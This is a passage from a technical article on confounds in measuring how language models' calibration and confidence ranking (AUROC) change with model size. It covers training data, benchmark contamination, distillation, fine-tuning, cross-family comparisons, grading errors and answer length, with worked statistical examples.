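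Each model also predicted the other's knowledge with an AUROC of at least 0.846, so most of the ranking quality in this test came from information available to both models, such as general difficulty.

A and B gave different results although they are the same size, so a test of self-knowledge can depend on the training text. The experiment doesn't show whether repetition or web text made the difference, because both changed at once. With only one model for each mix, the difference could also be due to chance.

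### Many collections of text at the same size

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) varied the training text much more systematically. It trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text, with three random seeds per combination, for a total of 1,050 models. Some collections differ in only one respect. For example, Dolma comes in a full version and in versions without code, without Reddit or without Flan, a set of tasks rewritten as instructions. Three others mix Dolma with a more heavily filtered web collection in different proportions.

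The choice of text had a large effect on accuracy. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), a later analysis, reports that the worst choice of text collection can lower accuracy by 12.1 percentage points at 1 billion parameters. Grimbly found that AUROC changed by 0.07 for every ten points of accuracy in the Qwen2.5 family. At that rate, the choice of text alone could change AUROC by about 0.08, which is more than Pythia models gained between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

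The effect of the training text also depends on model size. Magnusson and colleagues compared pairs of text collections and found that the better one at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion in about 80% of cases. Chance explains some of the reversals in the remaining cases, since accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some collections. But if some reversals are real, a researcher can't correct for the training text by subtracting the same amount at every model size.

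DataDecide measured accuracy and answer probabilities, not calibration or AUROC, but its models, checkpoints and text are public, so other researchers can calculate confidence metrics for the models. They should first compare training data collections at one model size. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger models also saw more text, and researchers can't separate the effects of model size and amount of text by comparing only the finished models.

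### Benchmark questions in the training text

Benchmark questions and answers can end up in the training text, which researchers call contamination. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, and it will probably be very confident in that answer.

Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and has an AUROC of 0.70. Now suppose 200 of the questions, half of which it had got right, are also in its training text. The model recalls all 200 answers with higher confidence than it has in any wrong answer. It now has 600 correct answers. The 200 recalled ones rank above every wrong answer, and the other 400 rank above a random wrong answer 70% of the time:

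AUROC = (200 × 1 + 400 × 0.70) / 600 = 0.80

Accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80, but the model is no better at judging its answers to new questions.

Contamination can also create a trend with model size even when every model trains on the same text. Hron and colleagues found that larger models recalled more of the facts they had been trained on. If a smaller model recalled only 50 of the 200 leaked answers, its accuracy would be 52.5% and its AUROC 0.73. A scaling study would report that AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.80, although both models would score 0.70 on new questions.

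Leaked answers can also hide mistakes in the answer key. A model that has memorized a wrong answer from the key is marked correct, so a reviewer who checks the answers marked wrong won't see that question.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that Google filtered benchmark questions out of Gemma 4's training data, but doesn't give the number removed. The models' pretraining data ends in January 2025, so questions written after that date offer an independent check. For models with public training text, such as Pythia and DataDecide, researchers can search the text for benchmark questions directly.

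### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next. If a sentence continues with "Paris", and the teacher gave "Paris" 70% and "Lyon" 20%, the student learns that "Lyon" was also plausible. Distillation therefore trains the student's uncertainty directly and could change a model's confidence without changing its answers.

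The best evidence on how this affects confidence comes from the study of 523 image classifiers. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers with the same architecture and training except for one method. Of the training methods they tested, distillation improved both AUROC and ECE the most, and students often did better than their teachers on both metrics. Distilling a classifier into a pruned version of itself (one with some parameters removed) usually improved only one of the two metrics, and pruning without distillation improved neither.

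Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger image dataset, had little effect: ECE improved slightly and AUROC fell. In a separate comparison of eight pairs of vision transformers, AUROC rose by only 0.16 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

One group of classifiers in the study was trained with both the larger dataset and distillation, and its uncertainty estimates were much better. Without the matched pairs, a researcher might have credited the larger dataset with an improvement that probably came from distillation.

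Distillation also changed how the metrics varied with size. Galil and colleagues report rank correlations between parameter count and each metric for four types of classifier, with and without distillation. In the table, positive numbers mean that larger models did better:

| Classifier type | Size and AUROC, not distilled | Size and AUROC, distilled | Size and calibration, not distilled | Size and calibration, distilled |
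|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | −0.79 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| ViT (weaker training recipes) | −0.04 | 0.71 | 0.41 | −0.77 |
| PiT | −0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| ResMLP | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.20 |

In all four types, the correlation between size and AUROC was higher with distillation, and the correlation between size and calibration was lower. The XCiT rows are the most informative because they have 28 models in each group, while the other distilled groups have only four each. The distilled XCiT models also differ in image resolution, which may explain part of the change.

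Distillation may affect language models differently from image classifiers. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that language models too can learn from teachers weaker than themselves, but a gain in language modeling doesn't necessarily improve confidence estimates. If the benefit seen in image classifiers carries over, distilling only the small members of a family would make size seem less important. Suppose that, without distillation, a small model would have an AUROC of 0.70 and a large one 0.75. If distillation raises the small model's AUROC to 0.73, the measured gain with size will be 0.02 instead of 0.05.

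### Recipes within a family

Developers often use distillation to make the smaller members of a model family. The table lists the pretraining tokens and distillation for three families with public weights, as their developers report them:

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Distillation in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | Yes |
| | 4 billion | 4 trillion | Yes |
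| | 12 billion | 12 trillion | Yes |
| | 27 billion | 14 trillion | Yes |
| Apertus | 0.5 billion | 1.7 trillion | Yes, from the 8-billion model |
| | 1.5 billion | 1.7 trillion | Yes, from the 8-billion model |
| | 4 billion | 1.7 trillion | Yes, from the 8-billion model |
| | 8 billion | 15 trillion | No |
| Ministral 3 | 3, 8 and 14 billion | 1 to 3 trillion, not listed by size | Yes, from a 24-billion model |

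All Gemma 3 models were trained with distillation, but the larger ones were trained on more text. In Shen's tests, the 12-billion-parameter model had a much lower ECE than the 1-billion-parameter model, but it had also been trained on six times as many tokens.

Apertus is an open model family from Switzerland. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) describe how they made its three smaller models. They trained these only on text from the final phase of the 8-billion model's training, which had the strictest quality filter. The smaller models therefore differ from the 8-billion model in token count, data mix and distillation. They share all of these with one another, so they make a much better scaling comparison without the 8-billion model. The smallest still has a somewhat different architecture, with more and narrower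 layers than the 1.5-billion model.

Mistral AI made its 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 by pruning a 24-billion model and training the result to match that model's probabilities. It then pruned an intermediate version of the 14-billion model to make the 8-billion one, and repeated the process to make the 3-billion one. Each smaller model therefore started from weights already trained in the larger ones before it.

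A pruned model's own token count leaves out the training of the larger model it came from. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared two ways of making a 4-billion-parameter model with 30 billion tokens. A model trained from scratch had an average accuracy of 55.5%, while one pruned from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reached 68.6%. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens.

The Ministral 3 family also shows that the training recipe can affect some abilities more than others. All three models scored higher than their 24-billion-parameter parent on MATH but lower on TriviaQA. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on MATH, compared with the parent's 55.8%, and 59.2% on TriviaQA, compared with the parent's 79.3%. The title *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) describes a similar pattern, although new training text could also explain Mistral's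 result.

Models trained on the same number of tokens can still have different training recipes. Panferov and colleagues list 36 trillion tokens even for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. But the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) credits "strong-to-weak distillation" for the reasoning ability of the family's smaller models. The Qwen3 curve that Tao and colleagues plotted may therefore include models trained by different methods.

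### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model to make it a useful assistant. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests and responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it writes responses, and a second model scores them by predicting people's preferences.

Zhu and colleagues tested instruction tuning on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which kept model size and pretraining constant. Tuning generally made calibration worse, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Calibration usually continued to worsen over three passes through the data.

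Alpaca, a set of examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 starting tasks, did more harm than an equal number of examples written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because Alpaca's examples are too similar to one another. They found that its responses varied less in meaning, but they didn't test whether this caused the difference.

The training method also mattered. With LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, ECE often changed by only about 0.001 between passes.

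RLHF did not significantly worsen the calibration of a model already instruction-tuned with Alpaca. But the researchers used LoRA for this stage too, which could be why. They measured only ECE, so the experiment doesn't show whether instruction tuning or RLHF affects ranking quality.

Reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence even when the model keeps choosing the same answers. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these probabilities are calibrated. If training rewards only correct answers, the model gets the most reward on average by always answering A. Its probability for A then moves toward 100%, but A is still correct only 60% of the time. On questions like this, ECE would rise from 0 toward 0.40 while the accuracy of the most probable answer stayed the same.

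Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models seemed poorly calibrated, but that a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several test sets. Much of the miscalibration therefore came from probabilities that were too extreme. This is compatible with the result from Zhu and colleagues, because they compared an RLHF model with one that instruction tuning had already changed.

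A temperature adjustment can also affect AUROC when questions have more than two options. Suppose a model gives the options in one question probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and the options in another 55%, 22.5% and 22.5%, so it is more confident in its first answer. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The top probabilities become 69% and 75%, so the model is now more confident in its second answer. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most image classifiers but worsened it for some. A scaling study should therefore apply the adjustment to every model or to none, and report both metrics before and after any adjustment.

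Some fine-tuning data targets the expression of uncertainty. Google's training data for Gemma 4 included examples that encourage hedging and refusals, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* credits such data with improving factual accuracy. A study that derives confidence from words like "probably" would measure the effect of these examples along with any effect of size. Refusals also change which questions a model answers, so the study needs to count them the same way at every model size.

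Fine-tuning can vary with model size even within one family. When Mistral AI trained the reasoning versions of Ministral 3, ordinary fine-tuning caused the 3-billion-parameter model to repeat itself and sometimes generate text without end. The company therefore used distillation from another reasoning model at that stage, but only for this size.

### Isolating one part of the recipe

The first step is to record the recipe of each model separately, with "unknown" wherever the developer gives no information:

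- training tokens, the number of passes over the text, and the tokens behind any model it was pruned from
- sources of the text, its cutoff date and any filtering of benchmark questions
- the teacher used for distillation and the stage at which the developer used it
- the data and methods for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Comparing base models removes most differences in fine-tuning. Answer probability and agreement among samples work for base models, but stated confidence usually requires a model that follows instructions. Some base models are also trained on instruction data, including the small Apertus models. *Ministral 3* reports that distillation during pretraining works better when the teacher has been fine-tuned, so a base model can pick up some effects of fine-tuning from its teacher.

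The researcher can then test the fine-tuned version of each base model on the same questions with the same confidence method. Suppose fine-tuning raises ECE from 0.05 to 0.10 in a small model and from 0.03 to 0.12 in a large one. The large model is better calibrated than the small one before fine-tuning but worse afterward. A researcher who tested only the fine-tuned models would conclude that calibration gets worse with size, and would miss that fine-tuning caused the reversal.

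Fine-tuning usually changes several things at once. To find out which one matters, a researcher can start from the same base model and change only the examples, only the training method or only the teacher. Repeating this at two or more model sizes shows whether the effect depends on size. Each version also needs several random seeds. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, as it did for some DataDecide models, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points even when their recipes are identical.

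## Comparing sizes across model families

Most model families come in only a few sizes, so researchers often pool several families to get a longer scaling curve. But families differ in how they are trained, and the largest models on the curve often come from different families than the smallest. The pooled trend then mixes the effect of size with the effect of family, and the two can have opposite signs.

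### A pooled trend that reverses the trend in every family

Suppose a study tests two families with three sizes each:

| Family | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 billion | 0.80 |
| X | 3 billion | 0.79 |
| X | 8 billion | 0.78 |
| Y | 14 billion | 0.86 |
| Y | 32 billion | 0.85 |
| Y | 70 billion | 0.84 |

For every tenfold increase in size, AUROC falls by 0.022 in family X and by 0.029 in family Y. But a single line fitted to all six models rises by 0.034 per tenfold increase. The study would report that self-knowledge improves with size, although the larger model is worse in every comparison within a family. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

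The pooled slope is a weighted average of a slope within families and a slope between them. Within families, the shared slope is −0.025. Between families, average AUROC is 0.06 higher in Y, whose models are typically about 11 times as large, so the slope is 0.058. The weights depend on where the variation in log size lies. In this example, 29% of it lies within families and 71% between them:

0.29 × (−0.025) + 0.71 × 0.058 = 0.034

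Testing the models on more questions would only estimate this misleading slope more precisely. It would help to compare the same sizes in both families. If each had models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, size would be unrelated to family, and the pooled slope would equal the average of the two families' slopes.

### A separate intercept and slope for each family

When the sizes don't match, we can give each family *f* its own intercept:

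AUROC = *α*<sub>*f*</sub> + *β* log₁₀ *N*

The intercept *α*<sub>*f*</sub> accounts for whatever raises or lowers all of a family's models equally, so the slope *β* reflects only comparisons within families. For the six models above, *β* is −0.025, and family Y is 0.086 better than family X at any given size. The 0.086 estimate is less certain than the slope because every model in X is smaller than every model in Y, so the estimate depends on both lines continuing beyond the sizes tested.

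Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Sloth* to predict benchmark scores for 30 families. Each family's intercept absorbs hidden differences such as data quality, while the effects of parameters and training tokens are the same in every family, so one model is enough to estimate a new family's intercept. They also treated a family's base and instruction-tuned versions as separate families, which is sensible for studying confidence too, since fine-tuning can change confidence a great deal.

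Family intercepts don't remove differences within a family. If a family's larger models were also trained on more text, *β* still combines the effects of parameter count and training text.

Fitting one slope to all families can also hide differences between them. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses unobserved family characteristics to account for differences in how strongly performance responds to size and training tokens. In Cao and colleagues' tests of generated text, the relationship between size and calibration error also varied between families.

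We can allow for this by giving each family its own slope, *β*<sub>*f*</sub>, but families often have too few model sizes to estimate it well. A line fits any two points perfectly, so with only two sizes we can't tell whether the trend is straight or how large the errors are. Maia Polo and colleagues avoided separate slopes partly because researchers often have only three to five models per family.

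A hierarchical model estimates a slope for each family but pulls uncertain slopes toward the average, so a family with two models has less influence than one with seven.

#### Why the number of families limits the conclusion

A claim about language models in general has to hold for families outside the study. In a test of such a claim, each family counts as one observation of the slope, however many models it contains.

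The slopes in the example, −0.022 and −0.029, are close. But with only two families, the 95% confidence interval for the average slope across families runs from −0.067 to +0.016. A third family could easily have a positive slope. Testing more sizes of X and Y would make the estimates of their slopes more precise but would reveal little about other families.

An analysis that treats 80 models from ten families as independent may report a very small margin of error, even though it has only ten observations of how a training recipe affects the trend.

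### Opposite trends among 523 image classifiers

Galil and colleagues tested 523 classifiers from two public collections on ImageNet, enough to compare pooled trends with trends within many families. They used the probability of the chosen label as confidence and calculated ECE with 15 bins. Across all the classifiers, ECE had almost no correlation with parameter count or accuracy. This contradicted an earlier, smaller study by Guo and colleagues, which suggested that larger networks were worse calibrated.

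The correlations were often strong within single families. The table gives rank correlations with parameter count for seven of the larger groups. Positive numbers mean larger models did better.

| Family | Models | Size and AUROC | Size and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT | 31 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| XCiT, not distilled | 28 | −0.79 | 0.94 |
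| NFNet | 13 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| RegNetX | 12 | 0.20 | −0.96 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.77 | −0.90 |

Both metrics show opposite trends with model size in XCiT and DLA, so conclusions drawn from either family alone would be correct for that family but wrong for the other.

Across the 43 groups that Galil and colleagues list, AUROC improved with size in 25 and got worse in 18, while calibration improved in 26 and got worse in 17. In 27 groups, one metric improved while the other got worse. Better AUROC went with lower (better) ECE in the 33 ResNets (a correlation of −0.74) but with higher ECE in the 28 undistilled XCiTs (0.76).

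Some of these trends could be due to chance. Of the 43 groups, 28 had fewer than ten models, and four models in random order have a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve. The two largest groups, EfficientNet and ResNet, had weak correlations. But chance can't plausibly explain correlations of −0.96 across 12 RegNetX models or 0.94 across 28 XCiT models, so the near-zero pooled correlation for ECE doesn't mean that size is irrelevant.

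The pooled correlation shows only that size by itself is almost useless for predicting the ECE of a classifier picked from these collections.

Differences between families can also outweigh the effect of size. Plex is a family of modified vision transformers designed partly to give good uncertainty estimates. Its AUROC rose with size, from 0.867 to 0.874 and then 0.877. Yet 18 ordinary vision transformers, including small ones with 22 and 36 million parameters, did better than the largest Plex. A plot that pooled all these models could show a flat or falling trend despite the rise within Plex.

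### Accuracy and confidence in 14 chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) ran a similar comparison on language models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They tested 14 chat models from seven series on five multiple-choice question sets, with two prompt wordings. They used the probability of the answer letter as the confidence score.

More accurate models tended to have higher AUROC (correlation 0.83), but accuracy was only weakly correlated with calibration error (−0.21), and most of the models were clearly overconfident. Plaut and colleagues concluded that, under current fine-tuning methods, ranking quality will improve as models become more capable but calibration will not.

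The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. With 14 models, a correlation of −0.21 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with a substantial improvement in calibration as accuracy rises. The interval is also calculated as if the models were independent, although most of them belong to the same family as another model in the study.

Across the 12 models with known parameter counts, the correlation between size and AUROC was 0.58. Plaut and colleagues suggest that extra parameters may help only by making models more capable overall. The higher correlation between accuracy and AUROC, 0.83, can't establish this, because size and accuracy rise together and the model families differ in other ways.

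#### The same data within families

Four of the families include models of clearly different sizes. Their results, averaged over all question sets and prompts, allow a direct comparison:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC gain per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7, 40 | 29%, 44% | 0.518, 0.596 | 0.103 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | 41%, 47%, 58% | 0.573, 0.601, 0.694 | 0.122 |
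| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | 59%, 78% | 0.712, 0.817 | 0.111 |
| Yi | 6, 34 | 52%, 69% | 0.668, 0.675 | 0.009 |

AUROC rises with size in all four families. The pooled slope across these nine models is 0.109, and the shared slope is 0.095 when each family has its own intercept. The two slopes are similar because every family includes a small and a large model, so the families differ little in average size.

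If we count each family once, the average slope is 0.087, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.169. Without Yi, the average is 0.112 and the interval narrows to 0.088–0.136, so including this one family makes the effect barely distinguishable from zero. Adding Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, from the same company, would lower the average, because AUROC fell from 0.635 to 0.616 between them even though Mixtral was 12 points more accurate.

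These slopes still include the effect of accuracy. In Falcon, Llama 2 and Llama 3, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.07 for every ten points of accuracy, similar to the rise Grimbly found in the Qwen2.5 family.

Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B were almost equally accurate, answering 58.6% and 58.3% of the questions correctly. The smaller model had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.712 against 0.694. Size may still have an effect at equal accuracy, because Llama 3 is a newer family that was trained differently, which could have made up for the 8B model's smaller size.

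Accuracy also does not explain some large differences in AUROC between families. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo had nearly the same accuracy (67.2% and 67.3%), but their AUROCs were 0.599 and 0.757. Part of this gap could come from the test set-up, because Plaut and colleagues stored each parameter of the open models in only 4 bits and accessed OpenAI's models through its own service.

Among the models studied, an accurate model probably ranks its answers well by confidence, so the correlation can help a buyer choosing from a similar collection. But the correlation doesn't show what would happen if a developer added parameters to one model and changed nothing else.

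### Different families at the same size

Uncertainty estimates can differ widely in quality between families, even among models of about the same size. Tao and colleagues asked 80 models to state their confidence on MMLU-Pro and concluded that larger models generally give better estimates. But AUROC at 7 to 9 billion parameters ranged from 0.495 for the first Mistral 7B to 0.712 for Qwen3-8B. In Llama 3.1, AUROC rose from 0.599 at 8 billion parameters to 0.638 at 70 billion and 0.712 at 405 billion, so the largest Llama model only matched a Qwen model about fifty times smaller.

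A smaller model from a newer generation can also do better than a larger, older one. Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.616 on the same test, slightly above the 0.611 of Gemma 2 27B. For models that take images and text, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* compared the effects of size and generation on a score for how well a single confidence threshold transfers. Going from 2 to 8 billion parameters within IVL3.5 raised the score from 65.3 to 70.8, and moving from IVL2 to IVL3.5 at 8 billion parameters raised it from 66.7 to 70.8. If a study's large models are also its newest, some of the apparent effect of size may come from generation.

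"Size" can also mean different things, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time. In tests by Tao and colleagues, its AUROC for stated confidence was 0.733, compared with 0.689 for the ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.691 for the 4-billion one. Depending on which parameter count is plotted, it could appear on a scaling curve as a good large model or an exceptional small one. A study should fix its definition of size in advance and check whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

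Some comparisons include models of undisclosed size. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found lower ECE and higher AUROC for GPT-4 than for Qwen2.5 7B and attributed the difference to scale. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count, so Plaut and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their size correlation. The same review notes that instruction tuning confounds comparisons between models, and that DeepSeek-R1's good calibration seemed to come more from reinforcement learning than from size.

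### Grading errors that differ by family

Family intercepts can't correct for a measurement error that affects some members of a family more than others. Even an error that is the same for every member of a family makes the intercepts meaningless as measures of self-knowledge. Grading is a common source of such errors, because families have different answering styles.

Cacioli compared four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, and the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperature settings, which control how random the answers are. This produced 224,000 graded answers. The confidence score was the average log-probability per token.

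An automatic grader marked an answer correct if its text exactly matched an accepted answer or was similar enough to one. This worked for answers like "Paris" but often failed for full sentences like "The capital of France is Paris", which some models wrote far more often than others. When Cacioli compared the grades with 1,200 human judgments, the grader had marked 53% of one model's correct answers as wrong, and 26% of another's.

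Grading errors of this size can make equally good models look different. Suppose two models both have 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85. If the grader misses 53% of the first model's correct answers and 26% of the second's, their measured accuracies are 28% and 44%. If the misses are unrelated to the models' confidence, the measured AUROCs are 0.70 and 0.75. The second model would seem more capable and better at judging its own answers.

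Cacioli's corrected grader also accepts a response that contains one of the listed answers. Agreement with the human judgments rose from 0.76 to 0.86. The table shows the TriviaQA results before and after the correction. Metacognitive information is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence score removes.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Metacognitive information, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
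|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.328 → 0.206 | 0.855 → 0.792 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.292 → 0.300 | 0.839 → 0.847 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.276 → 0.263 | 0.831 → 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.143 → 0.151 | 0.747 → 0.760 |

Before the correction, the ranking by metacognitive information was the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of −1.00. One plausible explanation was that an accurate model's remaining errors are near misses, which may be harder to detect. After the correction, Mistral fell from first to third in metacognitive information, and the rank correlation weakened to −0.80. The correlation was 0.00 on Natural Questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.

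Even with perfect grading, the original result would have been weak evidence because it rests on only four models. Four models in random order have a rank correlation of exactly −1.00 one time in 24, and of at least 0.80 in absolute value one time in three.

The correction lowered Mistral's AUROC, but it would have raised it if the grading errors had been unrelated to confidence. Mistral's confidence must therefore have been lower on the correct answers that the grader marked wrong than on its other correct answers. Answer length probably explains this difference. For instance, if Mistral was less confident in its full-sentence answers, its confidence would have predicted the grader's mistakes as well as its own.

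The corrected grades still contain errors. Human reviewers checked another 630 answers from seven models and found that 18.4% of those the new grader still rejected were correct. This rate varied by a factor of 2.4 across models.

Results within each model were more robust. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for Llama 3 Base, 24 for Llama 3 Instruct and 17 for Gemma 2. Ranking the models by this gain gave the same order as ranking them by metacognitive information. In all four models, metacognitive information was lowest on science and technology questions.

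The corrected AUROCs still range from 0.760 to 0.847, although the models are almost the same size. That spread of 0.087 is as large as the average gain from a tenfold increase in size in the four families Plaut and colleagues tested. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another therefore can't isolate a model-size effect of that magnitude.

#### Checking the grader on every model

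A grader that agrees with people 95% of the time on average can still agree with them much less often on one family's answers. Researchers should compare automatic and human grades separately for each model and report how often the grader rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) also uses models from three different companies to grade every short answer, and the majority decides. The graders don't see the answering model's reasoning, so a long explanation can't distract them from the final answer. During development, many models gave the same unlisted synonym, which showed that some lists of accepted answers were incomplete.

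### Answer length as a hidden predictor

Length can also predict correctness when the grades are right. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested three models that write out their reasoning before answering. Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning. Using the number of generated tokens as the only uncertainty score gave these AUROCs, averaged over four question sets:

| Model | Length alone | Length alone, among answers of similar length |
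|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.701 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.677 | 0.527 |
| Magistral Small | 0.678 | 0.523 |

For the last column, Braun and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by length, calculated AUROC within each group and averaged the results. Length then predicted almost nothing, as it should when the answers in a group are about equally long.

Length matching affected some confidence methods much more than others. TokUR, which measures how small random changes to the model affect its output, fell from 0.696 to 0.602. Average entropy over the reasoning, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, fell only from 0.673 to 0.658, making it the better of the two methods after matching.

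If a model reasons longer on questions that are hard for it, a user can still reasonably trust its long answers less. But a difference in AUROC between families may then reflect how developers trained the models to reason, not how well the models judge a finished answer. A study should report AUROC with and without length matching, along with the AUROC of length alone.

Braun and colleagues also showed that length can change a confidence score without changing the answer. They gave 24 short factual questions to Gemma 4, inserted counting sequences ("1, 2, 3, ...") of up to 20,000 tokens before its answer, and checked that it would still choose the same answer. Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens rose with the amount of filler, while scores that average it moved toward the value for the easily predicted filler. A model family that writes long, routine reasoning could therefore appear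 more or less confident than another depending on whether the score is a sum or an average.

### Tokenizers, prompts and missing answers

Tokenizers can create a similar difference because a word that is one token for one model may be several for another. Braun and colleagues therefore dropped different words from their word lists for each model. Suppose two models both assign a probability of 25% to the same answer, and confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the answer is one token for the first model and two for the second, the first model's confidence is 0.25 and the second's is √0.25, or 0.50. With four tokens, the second model's confidence would be 0.71.

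This directly affects ECE, but it affects AUROC only if token counts vary between answers, since otherwise the confidences keep the same order. For multiple-choice questions, using the probability of a single answer letter largely avoids the problem.

Prompts can also favor some families, so using one prompt for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Plaut and colleagues found no significant difference between their two prompt wordings, but both asked for a brief answer without an explanation. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* found that asking for step-by-step reasoning substantially improved calibration in some models, including DeepSeek-R1, and helped others only slightly. Testing several prompts on every model shows whether the ranking depends on the wording.

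Researchers also have to decide what to do when a model gives no usable answer. Tao and colleagues dropped such responses, which made up 17% of responses on average and up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for Qwen3-0.6B. Plaut and colleagues counted them as wrong, with a confidence of zero. This affected only 0.3% of their responses, but the choice can matter a lot when failures are common.

Suppose a model gives 500 correct answers, 400 wrong ones and 100 unusable ones, and its AUROC on the usable answers is 0.70. If we drop the unusable ones, accuracy is 56% and AUROC stays at 0.70. If we count them as wrong with zero confidence, accuracy is 50%, but AUROC rises to 0.76:

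(400 × 0.70 + 100 × 1) / 500 = 0.76

Refusals have the same effect in a study that marks them wrong and gives them zero confidence. Tao and colleagues used a judge model to rate hedging language and told it to assign zero confidence whenever an answer avoided the question. Under such a rule, a family that often refuses can have a higher AUROC than one that guesses, even if both rank their actual answers equally well.

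Dropping responses can also change which model looks more accurate. On the math set Omni-MATH, Braun and colleagues excluded responses that were cut off or had no readable answer, which left all 1,000 of Gemma 4's responses but on average only 926 of Qwen3.5's. Qwen3.5 got 87.0% of its scored responses right and Gemma 4 got 80.7%. If the excluded responses are counted as wrong, Qwen3.5's accuracy falls to 80.6% and its six-point lead disappears. A study that matched these models on accuracy would choose different questions depending on whether it dropped such responses or counted them as wrong, so it should report how many there were for every model and make the comparison both ways.

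## Checking a published claim about size and self-knowledge

A reader can usually use a paper's own tables to test its claim that self-knowledge improves with model size. The six checks below run from quickest to slowest, and if a claim fails either of the first two, the others may be unnecessary.

1. Identify what the metric measures besides self-knowledge. ECE falls when accuracy rises toward an unchanged confidence, the Brier score and AURC depend on accuracy directly, and AUROC depends on which questions a model gets wrong. Lower average uncertainty is no evidence of self-knowledge, because an overconfident model has it too.
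2. Find each model's accuracy on the questions behind the metric. If the paper omits it, a reader can sometimes recover it from other columns.
3. Compare training tokens, data mix, distillation and fine-tuning across the sizes. If these change with size, the slope describes the developer's whole recipe and not the parameter count.
4. Redraw the trend within each family, because a pooled trend can rise while the trend in every family falls.
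5. Find out how the researchers graded the answers and what they did with unusable ones, separately for each model.
6. Work out how precise the trend is, first across questions and then across models.

### The precision of an AUROC

Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula gives the standard error of an AUROC from the AUROC itself (*θ*), the number of correct answers (*C*) and the number of wrong answers (*W*).

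standard error = √( [*θ*(1 − *θ*) + (*C* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *θ*²) + (*W* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *θ*²)] / (*CW*) )

Here *Q*₁ = *θ*/(2 − *θ*) approximates the probability that two random correct answers both have higher confidence than a random wrong answer. *Q*₂ = 2*θ*²/(1 + *θ*) approximates the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than each of two random wrong answers.

For an AUROC of 0.80, *Q*₁ − *θ*² is 0.0267 and *Q*₂ − *θ*² is 0.0711. A model with 95% accuracy on 1,000 questions has 950 correct and 50 wrong answers. The sum in the square brackets is 0.16 + 949 × 0.0267 + 49 × 0.0711, or about 29. Dividing by 950 × 50 and taking the square root gives 0.025. The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies:

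| Accuracy on 1,000 questions | Correct | Wrong | Standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 950 | 0.038 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 800 | 200 | 0.015 |
| 95% | 950 | 50 | 0.025 |
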